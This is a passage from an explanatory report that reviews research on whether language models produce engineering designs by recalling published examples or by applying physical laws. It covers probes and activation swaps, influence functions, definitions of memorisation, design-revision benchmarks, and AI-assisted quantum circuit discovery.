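| *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* | Yes, without a task | No | Only equipment for experiments |
| ARC Prize | Yes, the rules of a game | Yes, by planning moves | No |

An engineer rarely has to discover a law before designing something. Someone who wants a rocket for weaker gravity can tell the model the new value. A low score on LongChang or DiscoverPhysics therefore isn't good evidence that a model would design badly in an altered world, because the design task wouldn't include the hardest part of those tests, which is discovering the law.

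No test measured only whether the model could work out the consequences of an altered physical law it was given. Zhang deliberately avoided this, reasoning that deducing results from a stated rule is a different ability from finding the rule. The closest any came was Zhang's prediction stage, in which the model used a law it had written down itself.

Those predictions suggest where a design might go wrong. The models made no errors when a question needed one simple proportion, but many when they had to apply one rule to swings, temperatures, spins and orbits together. Designing a real machine is usually more like the second case. A rocket in Decay World would lose speed, engine heat and spin at the same time, and its designer would have to apply the 1% loss to each without reverting to a familiar formula for any of them.

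## What do a model's internal workings and training data reveal?

Every test so far has relied on a model's answers. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model as it runs, or look for the training documents that influenced an answer. This evidence could distinguish recall from physics even when both would lead to the same design, as with the 25 mm bracket. But most of it comes from small networks that predict motion rather than from language models that design things.

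### A network that predicts orbits without gravity

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Newton's law of gravitation later explained the ellipses and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them.

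Their network was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million weights. It trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, with planets' coordinates in place of words. Its predictions of new orbits were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions follow the true values, and 1 is perfect.)

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends toward when it generalises from a few examples. The probe has five steps:

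1. Choose a theory of the system and list the quantities that fully describe its state under that theory. For orbits under Newton's laws, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make up many small datasets in which the output depends only on that state. Vafa and colleagues made 100, with 100 examples each.
3. Train a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Have every copy predict the outputs for inputs outside its dataset.
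5. Compare the predictions. Inputs in similar states should get similar predictions from each copy, and inputs in different states should usually get different ones. A second model that receives the true state directly sets the standard.

A hundred examples leave most outputs undetermined, so each copy's remaining predictions depend on the tendencies it already has. In a network that represented orbits in Newton's terms, those predictions would depend on masses, positions and velocities. Instead, the orbit transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

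Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict gravitational force itself. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger experiment they used about 9,000 simulated systems and only the strength of the force, which should follow

$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance at all. A simple method that looked up the two most similar true states recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the data were good enough to find it.

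In a similar experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board in the game Othello from a list of moves. The network often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. This suggests that such networks learn roughly as much about the board as they need to predict the next move.

### Did general-purpose language models do any better?

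Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave a number called the "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for the rest. They didn't tell the models that the outcomes were gravitational forces. Across five solar systems, most of the models' predictions were poor.

The task is easy for anyone who guesses what the numbers are. In the published example, a planet at (−26.06, −7.01) has an outcome of about 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. Its squared distance from the sun is about 728, and multiplying the two gives 0.0212. Under Newton's law that product stays the same all along the orbit. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome should be

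$$\frac{0.0212}{657} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$$

Vafa and colleagues don't make this calculation. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. They may have failed to recognise unlabelled numbers as forces, or lost accuracy while writing out 450 answers. Someone asking for a bracket would name the load, so failure on this test is weak evidence about design. These models are also well over a year old.

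### Which changes made force appear?

The orbit transformer might have failed because transformers can't learn such laws, or because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility by making three changes to the setup.

Liu and colleagues first changed how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, which started out random, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's codes only partly reflected the bins' order, with an R² of about 0.86. A network needs accurate positions to calculate distances, and it needs distances to calculate gravity, so they gave their own networks plain coordinates instead.

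With plain coordinates, however, small errors built up over long orbits, because the network feeds each prediction back in as the next input. Eventually the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs.

The network now predicted orbits well, but its internal numbers matched Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses better than Newton's explanation of them by force. They encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The third change was to let the network see only the two latest positions instead of the last 100. It then encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

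The reason lies in how Newton's laws work over short steps. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the planet's position, $\mathbf{a}$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between observations, then approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{next}} = 2\mathbf{r}_{\text{now}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{before}} + \mathbf{a}\,\Delta t^2$$

A network given only two positions has everything in this formula except the acceleration, which depends on gravity. If it is given 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve without using gravity.

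So the failure isn't inherent in transformers. But the ellipse-fitting network predicted distant positions more accurately than the force-based one, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only accurate prediction can therefore favour the method that uses less physics.

The result for force is also less striking than it sounds, because the formula above can be rearranged to give the acceleration from three successive positions. Any network that stores all three positions accurately therefore also contains the acceleration, whether or not the network uses it as a force. Liu and colleagues showed that force could be read from the network, but not that the network would apply it to a new task.

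Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, attribute the orbit experiment's result to the inductive bias probe itself. They repeated the experiment and read the force from the network before any further training. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, their readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After the further training that the probe requires, the correlation was 0.05. The network had lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass. They argue that training on a narrow dataset, in which every star had the same mass, had overwritten what the network had learned.

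That objection fits the solar-system experiment better than the larger one, where the stars' masses varied tenfold. Even the untouched network's forces were off by about 25% on average. Vafa and colleagues could also answer that knowledge is of little use if a network loses it as soon as someone trains it for a related task. In part, one side is measuring what a network contains and the other what it can do with it.

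### How do researchers read and change a model's activations?

Both replies to Vafa and colleagues depend on probing. Each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for a given input. To build a probe, researchers record the activations for many inputs where they know some quantity, such as force. They then fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the quantity from the activations. If the formula works on new inputs, the activations contain information about that quantity.

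Probes work on language models too. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes probes trained on 10,000 sentences that place one object above, below, left or right of another. The probes identified the relation from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with high accuracy. But the sentences state the relation outright, so the activations may only have retained the word itself, such as "left".

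A causal intervention goes further by changing the activations and observing the output. Suppose a language model receives two bracket requests that differ only in reach, 200 mm and 400 mm. Researchers find the direction in its activations that encodes reach, then copy the value from the 400 mm request into the 200 mm one. If the model's answer changes from 25 mm to 35 mm, the model uses the reach and scales its answer correctly. An answer of 50 mm would suggest a cruder rule, and an unchanged 25 mm would suggest that the reach had no effect.

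Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, used this kind of swap to show that a network can contain a quantity without using it. They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next position and speed from its current ones. A probe could read the pendulum's energy from the activations perfectly. They then overwrote the energy in one run with its value from another:

$$h' = h + \hat{u}\,(\hat{u}\cdot h_{\text{donor}} - \hat{u}\cdot h)$$

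Here $h$ is the list of activations, $h_{\text{donor}}$ is the list from the other run, and $\hat{u}$ is the direction that encodes energy. If the network used energy, its prediction should have shifted with the new value, but the correlation between the two was −0.01. Position and speed already determine where a pendulum goes next, so the network could predict the motion without using energy.

The same thing happened in Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter fluid-flow model trained by other researchers. A probe read the fluid's kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92, but swapping the encoded value barely changed the model's prediction.

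A bracket shows how a quantity can be readable even if the model never calculates it. Taking logarithms of the bending formula gives

$$\log h = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log 6 + \log F + \log L - \log b - \log \sigma)$$

which is just a weighted sum of the logarithms of the load, reach, width and allowed stress. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) cites evidence that language models store whole numbers on roughly a logarithmic scale. If a model held the four numbers from the request in this form at one point in the text, a probe could read the correct depth there, although the model had done nothing but remember the request. The probe would have done the engineering.

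The difference matters when conditions change. Liao and Cao tested 12 models on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe could read the relevant quantity perfectly from all 12, but when the shortcut stopped working, six models kept an accuracy of 100% and the other six fell to 14%. The swap had separated these two groups in advance, which the probe could not have done.

A single intervention that has no effect does not prove that a model ignores a quantity. If the network stores several copies of the quantity, changing one may have no effect because the network relies on the others. For this reason, Liao and Cao acknowledge that their method underestimates how much a network uses a quantity. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) also warns that results depend on which prompts researchers pair, how much of the network they change at once and how they measure the effect.

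A more thorough method is to vary a physical quantity across its whole range. In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) did this with a transformer that turns recordings of a walking person into radar signals. By the Doppler law, the radar frequency is proportional to the person's speed towards the radar. Chen and colleagues scaled that speed up, down and into reverse, and checked whether the predicted frequency followed. They then let the change pass through only some of the network's 18 components, and found that nine were enough to recover 91% of the network's agreement with the law. The equivalent for a bracket would be to vary the reach smoothly and find the components that make the depth grow with the square root of the reach.

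### Physical quantities inside language models

The closest work on a general-purpose language model is Song, Bae and colleagues' *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025). They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, the past positions of three masses joined by springs, written as digits, and had it continue the series for the third mass. Its predictions became more accurate as the history grew from 32 steps to 512.

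Some of the model's activations rose and fell with the energy of the springs and masses, though nobody had mentioned energy. These correlations were strongest in the middle layers and grew with the length of the history and the size of the model, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The activations did not correlate in this way with random numbers of the same size as the energy.

Song and colleagues then tested whether the model used these activations. They calculated how much a tiny change in each one would affect the probability of the digits the model wrote. The activations that followed energy most closely tended to have the most effect in successful forecasts, but there was no clear pattern in failed ones. Activations that followed only the position of the mass had no special effect in either case, which makes it less likely that the model was just copying numbers from the prompt.

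This suggests an implicit physical model, but it is weaker than evidence from a swap, because Song and colleagues estimated the effects instead of replacing the energy and observing a new forecast. They did so partly because they saw no clear way to push a model along a continuous physical scale. An activation that tracks energy may also track something that matters more, such as how widely the masses are swinging. The failed forecasts were also all of one kind, with the model writing nearly the same number over and over.

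Direct intervention has so far given clearer evidence that models use a shortcut than that they use physics. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) uses groups of four physics problems that differ only in one irrelevant detail. In one group, a 2 kg object moves at 6 metres per second in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m², and the model has to give the kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave that answer was 2.8 times lower with the largest floor than with the smallest.

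In half of 140 such groups, an irrelevant detail cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65. For Llama-3.1-8B, it did so in 23% of the groups. The effect was largest when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem, where the right answer was a torque of 6.928 newton-metres, mentioning a separate machine with a torque of 6.9 cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of more than 20,000.

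Mishra and colleagues then switched off four attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. On 20 strongly affected groups, this removed almost all of the effect, while random changes of the same size removed about 2% of it. Switching off the heads overcorrected in some groups, so they probably do other things too. The result shows that this model's response to a physics problem depends partly on how similar the numbers look. This dependence can coexist with a sound method, since the model still got the floor-area problem right.

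Researchers know more about how language models handle plain numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that models of different sizes and from different developers represent numbers with similar wave-like patterns, and that these patterns affect how accurately the models do arithmetic. This helps explain how a model could calculate without writing anything down, but it doesn't show that the model can select the right quantities to combine when it sizes a beam.

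### Which training documents shaped an answer?

Another approach is to trace an answer back to the training text. The ideal method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes, but a single training run of a large model costs far too much for that. Influence functions estimate the result instead. If a document $z$ counted slightly more in training, the log-probability of an answer would change in proportion to

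$$\nabla \log p(\text{answer})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \log p(z)$$

Each $\nabla$ term shows which changes to the weights would make the answer, or the document, more probable. $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change, and researchers have to approximate it because a large model has billions of weights. A document scores highly if training on it makes the model more likely to give that answer.

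Laura Ruis and colleagues applied this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They measured how much documents totalling 2.5 billion tokens influenced the answers of two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, to factual questions and to simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a mostly different set of documents. For the mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually didn't contain the answer. The same documents tended to influence many questions of the same type, and they often demonstrated a method with formulas or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models answered the mathematical questions by applying procedures learned from many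 examples rather than by retrieving answers.

Both models are now old, and 2.5 billion tokens is a very small part of a large model's training data, so the sample may have missed some documents that contain the answers. But the same method could test how a model arrives at the bracket's 25 mm depth. The most influential documents should be descriptions of brackets made from 25 mm bar if the model recalls the depth, and should include worked examples of the bending formula for beams of other sizes if it derives it.

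Such a test would detect close copying more easily than use of a rule of thumb. If the model had absorbed a rule from thousands of pages, the test would show many documents each contributing a little, as it would for a procedure. The test also couldn't distinguish explicit derivation from an implicit physical model, because a network might learn both from the same textbooks.

Later tools can search far more text but look for something simpler. *OLMoTrace* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, takes seconds to find passages in an Olmo model's answer that match its training data word for word. It would detect a bracket description copied from a tutorial but miss one that had been reworded, and a match on a common phrase such as "25 mm flat bar" would be very weak evidence of copying. A match also doesn't show that the document caused the answer, since the model might have learned the phrase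 elsewhere.

### What counts as memorisation?

Judging whether a model memorised a design requires a definition of memorisation. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) compare three in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. All three use the model's loss on a text, which measures how badly the model predicts that text.

| Definition | A model has memorised a text if | What the tester needs |
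|---|---|---|
| Recollection | its loss on the text is below a fixed threshold | the model, the text and a threshold |
| Counterfactual | its loss is lower than that of a second model at the same stage of training, which trained without the text | the training data and a second training run |
| Contextual | its loss is lower than the best the second model ever reaches | the same, with the loss recorded throughout the second run |

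Recollection is the easiest definition to test, but it counts too much as memorisation. By this definition, a model that can write out the numbers from 1 to 1,000 has memorised them, although it could be counting. The other two definitions allow for what the model could have worked out from everything else it read. Ghosh and colleagues compare an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker can guess many of the words from the grammar and meaning, and so has less to memorise.

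The three definitions can give different results for the same text. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.15 on a sentence that gives a bracket's dimensions, and the threshold for recollection is 0.2. A second model, trained without that sentence, has a loss of 0.25 at the same stage of training and later reaches 0.14. The first model has memorised the sentence under the recollection definition, because its loss is below the threshold. It has also memorised it under the counterfactual definition, with a score of (0.25 − 0.15)/0.25 = 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. It hasn't under the contextual definition, because the second model eventually reached a lower loss without training on the sentence.

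Ghosh and colleagues tested the three definitions of memorisation on 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights, mostly using artificial languages whose rules they had written. As the models learned the languages better from more training data, measured memorisation rose under the recollection definition and fell under the other two. So a model that recites many standard designs may do so partly because it has learned what good designs have in common.

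They also found that models had always memorised some texts by the time their predictions of new texts were at their best. The models memorised while they learned, much as the clock-arithmetic network kept its memorised sums while it formed a general rule.

Only the recollection definition is practical to test on a commercial model. A tester could give the model the opening of RocketPy's tutorial and see whether it continues with Calisto's exact dimensions. If it does, the model can recall Calisto, but it might still have designed its RocketBench entry without relying on that memory.

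The other definitions also have a problem with designs, because they depend on what happens when one particular text is left out of training, and thousands of pages describe much the same bracket. A model trained on the rest would probably still predict the missing page well. The contextual definition would then count the 25 mm bracket as learned from context, even if the model had only absorbed a standard size. To test design recall, researchers would have to remove every page that gives the standard size while keeping those that teach the bending formula, but many textbooks put both on the same page.

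### How much of this applies to a model that designs things?

The orbit results don't apply straightforwardly to large language models. Vafa and colleagues' network never read anything about gravity, while a language model has read Newton's law thousands of times, with explanations, so the network's failure to discover the law from coordinates doesn't suggest that a language model lacks it. Liu and colleagues' success doesn't carry over either, because it depended on hiding all but the last two positions, and language models read long prompts. Their finding that better prediction can come from less physics is more likely to hold generally, since language models are also pretrained to predict.

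The warning about probes applies to a network of any size, because it concerns what a probe can prove. The findings on actual language models are more likely to generalise, but they come from models with 0.6 billion to 35 billion weights. Song and colleagues found stronger correlations with energy in larger models, which is a reason to expect more physical structure in the largest ones, but nobody can confidently extend the trend that far.

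Current models also do much of their work in written reasoning. When a model writes out the bending formula and fills in the numbers, part of the calculation is in the text, and the model's activations at any one moment may represent only the next step. Probes would reveal more about a design that the model gives without reasoning in writing first.

Outsiders can't read the activations of Claude or GPT models or search their training data, so only the developers could run these tests on the models that design best. Outside researchers could instead use Olmo 3, whose weights and training data are public, though its designs may be worse.

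None of the studies described here examined a model while it produced an engineering design. The language models in these studies filled in forces, continued a series of positions, solved short physics problems or did simple mathematics. Because a single design can mix recall and physics, researchers would have to trace each of the 28 settings in a RocketBench entry separately.

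## What do later attempts reveal about the first one?

Outside researchers can't inspect the strongest models, but they can watch how those models respond when a design fails. A model that knows why one bracket holds should be better able to work out why another failed than a model that only remembers a bracket. A model's revisions might therefore be evidence of how it arrived at its first design.

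### Does poor revision point to recall?

Some results invite the following argument:

1. A designer who understands the physics of a device can usually tell from a failed test what to change.
2. Some models produce good first designs but revise them poorly.
3. Those models therefore probably don't understand the physics, and their good first designs came from recall.

RocketBench fits the second premise fairly well because, on the altitude task, the expert started below three of the models but had overtaken them by the fifth attempt. Other tests fit it less well. Guo and colleagues found that models improved over ten rounds of revision in EngDesign. On the hardest Interphyre puzzles, GPT-6 Astra almost always failed at first but solved most of them after experimenting.

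The first premise depends on what the designer learns from the failed test. Suppose a rocket on the K700W motor weighs 10 kg. Ignoring air resistance, it peaks at about 2,180 metres instead of 3,048. A designer who knows that height is roughly inversely proportional to the square of mass would reduce the mass to

$$10 \times \sqrt{\frac{2180}{3048}} \approx 8.5 \text{ kg}$$

and the second rocket would peak at about 3,100 metres. A designer who knew only that lighter rockets fly higher might reduce the mass in simple proportion, to 7.2 kg, and the rocket would overshoot to about 4,430 metres.

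If the designer receives only RocketBench's altitude score, which would be 35.8 out of 50, they can't tell whether to remove mass or add some, because a rocket that peaked at 3,910 metres would get the same score. They could try to calculate the answer, but a faulty calculation may have produced the first rocket. A poor revision after this kind of feedback is therefore weak evidence about whether the first design rested on physics or recall.

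Good revision can be weak evidence too. After the 10 kg and 7.2 kg rockets, someone who knew no physics could draw a straight line between the two results and read off 8.9 kg for the target height. That rocket would peak at about 2,810 metres, only 8% too low. The first revision after detailed feedback is therefore the most revealing one, because the designer has only one result and can't yet interpolate. (With all 28 settings free to vary, interpolation would take many more attempts.)

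A model could also identify what to change but put the new part in the wrong place, or keep adjusting a poor basic design instead of trying another. A study of machines built from blocks found signs of both problems and of uninformative feedback.

### Revising machines made of blocks

*Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind *ABench-Physics*) introduced a test called BesiegeField, which uses Besiege, the same building game as BuildArena. Its seven families of tasks are moving along the ground, throwing, delivering an object, jumping, lifting, flying and transmitting motion through gears.

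The model can use 27 kinds of part. It starts from a root block and adds parts one at a time, naming the existing part and the face to which each new one attaches. The simulator lets the finished machine settle, then activates its powered parts on a fixed schedule, so the score doesn't depend on how well the model can steer. A machine with badly overlapping or wrongly attached parts scores zero.

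Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of working:

- In one-shot design, a single model writes out its reasoning and then a complete machine.
- In iterative design, a model criticises the first machine, the simulator runs it, and a model edits it in light of the results. Each round produces several edited versions, and a search program continues from the best.
- In hierarchical design, one model divides the machine into modules with different functions, and other models build them one by one. The result then goes through the same revision process.

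The model produced better designs with simulator feedback than in one shot, especially when the failure suggested a particular edit, such as when a machine drove the wrong way, a launcher didn't release its boulder, or a part broke. A score alone helped less than a description of what had happened, because it ranked the machines without showing which attachment or support was at fault. Giving the model a history of its earlier edits also reduced repeated mistakes.

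Part of the gain from iteration may come from selection, since the search keeps the best of several edits. But selection can't explain why a description helped more than a score, because a score is enough to pick the best edit. The models must have used some of the description's extra information to decide what to change. We would expect a designer with some grasp of the machine to do this, although a few remembered rules, such as "if it drives backwards, turn the wheels round", could account for some of it.

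Many of the failures were spatial. Models turned parts the wrong way, attached them to the wrong part or left out supports. Sometimes a model described a reasonable mechanism but built something else. For example, a model might correctly explain that a catapult needs an arm, a pivot and a counterweight, but attach the boulder's holder to the frame instead of the arm. The arm would then swing without throwing the boulder.

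A correct explanation doesn't prove that the model understood catapults, since it could have recalled the explanation too. But there is fairly good evidence that building was a separate difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues gave other models a plan written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models built machines that followed the intended mechanism more closely and often performed better, but many still had construction faults. Models also did much worse when they had to list each part's coordinates than when they attached parts to one another, and in several set-ups a summary of the machine's three-dimensional layout helped them. A catapult works the same way whichever format describes it, so ignorance of mechanics can't explain the difference between formats.

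Planning a machine in modules helped when the plan was sound, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's plans were sound more often. With weaker models, modular planning could do harm, because the models that worked from the plan kept improving parts of a mechanism that could not work.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the parts and some of the tasks to newcomers, with only brief instructions. The newcomers found the tasks hard too, and didn't immediately build consistently good machines. But they switched between planning, quick trials and major redesigns, while the models tended to settle on a mechanism and keep making small edits to it.

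This looks like recall, as if the model couldn't move away from the first design it remembered. However, the iterative procedure has the model edit its current machine rather than start again, which may explain some of the narrowness. A fairer comparison would let the model discard its machine at any point. The humans were also beginners, so the comparison doesn't show how an engineer would revise.

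Training led to similarly narrow changes. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on 9,982 machines that Gemini 2.5 Pro had designed and explained, then used reinforcement learning with scores from the simulator. The best designs improved, as in RocketBench, but the model mostly adjusted positions, supports and orientations within a familiar mechanism and rarely found a different one. Evidently, a model can raise its score a good deal by refining a mechanism it already uses.

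The models in this test were not the newest available, so models in late 2026 may be able to do more than its results show.

### When to repair and when to start again

An older experiment, the dart-launching contest in *ChatGPT as an inventor*, gave a model more freedom to change its approach. In October 2023, six pairs each had 48 hours and about $30 to build a launcher. Five pairs were mechanical engineering graduate students who made their own decisions. The sixth pair, two recent graduates, followed ChatGPT's instructions for what to build and reported the results back to it.

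ChatGPT's team came second. It made 15 prototypes, while the student teams made between nine and 22. Seven of the 15 explored new ideas, a slightly larger share than in any other team. Those seven covered only compressed air, springs and elastic, which were also the students' three main ideas. The model could have suggested all three from recall alone.

In the study, ChatGPT abandoned promising concepts when it ran into minor problems, but it also showed design fixation, staying with an idea for too long. In both cases, it misjudged whether a failure required a repair or a new approach.

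A rough calculation can help with that decision. Suppose a spring stores 0.5 joules and the dart weighs 1 gram. If all the energy went into the dart, it would leave at

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5}{0.001}} \approx 32 \text{ m/s}$$

A dart that leaves at only 10 metres per second has received a tenth of the energy, so the launcher probably has a fault worth fixing, such as friction. If the dart already leaves at 28 metres per second, it has received nearly 80%, and small adjustments can't add much. The designer then needs a stronger spring or another mechanism. (This example isn't from the contest.)

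ChatGPT's poor decisions might mean that it couldn't make such estimates, but there are other possible causes. It had trouble keeping track of the conversation, and its descriptions were often unclear to the people building the launcher. The team also reached its message limit at the end of the first day and used an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, until the next morning. If a model loses track of why an earlier launcher failed, it will revise the design badly even if it can do the physics. Human designers also fixate, as Jansson and Smith showed with students.

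The contest is mainly of historical interest now, because it had only one ChatGPT team and the model is three years old.

### Writing down the assumptions first

A failed design can also be hard to revise because the designer's assumptions are hidden. Wilhelm and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the design assumptions into an engineering model, which a conventional program then used to choose the parts.

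They tried this on a small four-propeller drone and a wheeled robot that follows a line. Each design combines parts from catalogues, with about 77 billion possible combinations for the drone and 22 trillion for the robot. For comparison, they also had GPT-5.5 choose the parts directly. For each machine, it produced five first-attempt designs for each of three goals (low cost, high speed and heavy payload), making 30 in all.

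None of the 30 designs could be confirmed as workable under the finished engineering models, which had 34 constraints for the drone and 61 for the robot. Twenty-three broke at least one constraint, and the other seven used parts with missing catalogue data. GPT-5.5 did adapt its designs to the stated goal, but it didn't satisfy all the requirements together.

That sounds damning, but the constraints contained assumptions that GPT-5.5 hadn't seen when it chose the parts. One of the drone's equations gives the power needed to hover:

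$$P = \frac{(mg)^{3/2}}{\eta\sqrt{2\rho A}}$$

Here $m$ is the drone's total mass, $g$ is gravitational acceleration, $\rho$ is air density, $A$ is the area that the four propellers sweep, and $\eta$ is their efficiency. A 1 kg drone with propellers 127 mm across needs about 158 watts to hover at the engineering model's efficiency of 0.55. If everything else uses 5 watts and the drone can use 80% of the battery's energy, as in the engineering model, a ten-minute flight needs a battery of about 34 watt-hours. At an efficiency of 0.70, the battery would need about 27 watt-hours.

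So a 30 watt-hour battery is adequate for this invented drone under one efficiency assumption and too small under the other, although both designers would have used the same physics. The equation doesn't determine which efficiency is right, and someone may have to measure it. A designer can therefore understand the physics and still lack the number they need to fix a design, which is a problem for the first premise of the argument from revision.

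Experts also disagree over such assumptions. An engineer independently wrote a model of the line-following robot, and a solver found its 69 best designs. Only 29 of them met every constraint in the model that GPT-5.5 had helped to write, and missing data left six more uncertain. Of 34 designs from that model, seven met every constraint in the engineer's. Much of the disagreement was about the battery, because the engineer's model counted all of its listed energy as usable. GPT-5.5's direct designs still did worse than the engineer's: 14 of its 15 line-following robots broke a constraint, and the last was uncertain. But GPT-5.5 had no solver to search the catalogues, as the engineer did.

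Revising the assumptions also changed which designs looked best. Of the 43 best designs from an early version of the robot's engineering model, 24 met the final version's constraints. A later version added drag at the robot's rear contact point and used more cautious constants, and 22 of its 32 designs met the final constraints. Engineers supplied some of the corrections from their observations of real robots, so the finished model doesn't show what GPT-5.5 could have written alone.

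GPT-5.5 could write down a good deal of relevant physics for machines it failed to design directly, so its failures can't be explained by missing knowledge alone. An explicit physical model also makes it easier to test how a language model revises its work. If the drone's battery runs out after eight minutes, a tester can ask which equation or constant to change, instead of asking for another drone. A language model that lowers its efficiency estimate has found a plausible cause, while one that just picks a bigger battery may have fixed this drone without learning anything it could use for the next.

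### Can recall produce a design better than any published one?

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had improved on the best published quantum circuits, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations on qubits, a quantum computer's units of information, so it is more like a program than a machine.

*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) covers eight tasks from fields such as chemistry, optimisation and number theory. In seven of them, the new circuits used both fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive three-qubit operations. Saving both is difficult because a quantum circuit can't simply erase its intermediate results. It has to either keep them, which takes up qubits, or undo the steps that produced them, which takes more gates.

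Claude proposed each circuit as a Python program. A separate evaluator program checked it and returned a score and any errors, and Claude then revised the circuit. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？* that the score was the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the number of qubits in use at once. One task took about 53 hours, during which people occasionally asked Claude to explore more widely.

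Copying a whole design can't explain these results. A copied circuit would need as many gates and qubits as the original, so it could equal the best published circuit but not beat it. It is hard to believe that the training data contained a better circuit that specialists had overlooked for each of the seven tasks.

Even when a design's overall architecture is new, its parts and methods may be recalled. The eighth task was modular inversion, a kind of division used in cryptography. Modulo 7, for example, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Bernstein and Yang published a method called divsteps in 2019 that finds such inverses efficiently on ordinary computers. It was impractical on quantum computers because the circuit had to keep a record of the choices made at each step. The new circuit has a new overall architecture, but it is built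 around divsteps. It works out some of the choices from the numbers left at the end of each step, and records only those that would take a lot of computation to recover.

Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*, used a similar process to design circuits that calculate the payout of complicated financial contracts. They state that the circuits build on published components, combining known kinds of adder, lookup table and multiplication shortcut. Yet the number of gates multiplied by the number of qubits was 2.4 to 5.5 times lower than for reference circuits that already used efficient published methods. On one of the tasks set by Gu and colleagues, they also cut that product by 28% compared with the best published circuit.

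One of Sharma and Lau's results resembles an altered-task test. A compact circuit for one contract relied on convenient ratios between numbers in the original problem. When they changed how much the asset prices varied and how closely those prices moved together, a direct adaptation of that circuit needed 5.6 times the resources of the ordinary reference circuit. Circuits designed afresh for the new numbers needed up to 4.3 times fewer resources than the reference. The first circuit was not a general solution, but the design process could find another one for the new numbers. These results don't show whether the AI agents understood why the old ratios had stopped working or just searched again.

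Search can achieve a lot with mediocre proposals. If each new circuit had only a 1% chance of beating the record, 300 independent proposals would beat it at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

Improvements also compound when each round starts from the best circuit so far. Eleven successive cuts of 20% leave less than a tenth of the original value. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a tenfold gain could come from many modest changes and an evaluator that reliably picks the good ones.

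Other projects from the same autumn also relied on long cooperation. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes teams of agents that shared findings through wikis and discussed ideas at organised conferences, while a proof checker verified their programs. The agents improved on earlier results by up to 1.4 times in parallel search and 290 times in quantum arithmetic. After such a process, it would be hard to tell what any one agent's first idea had contributed.

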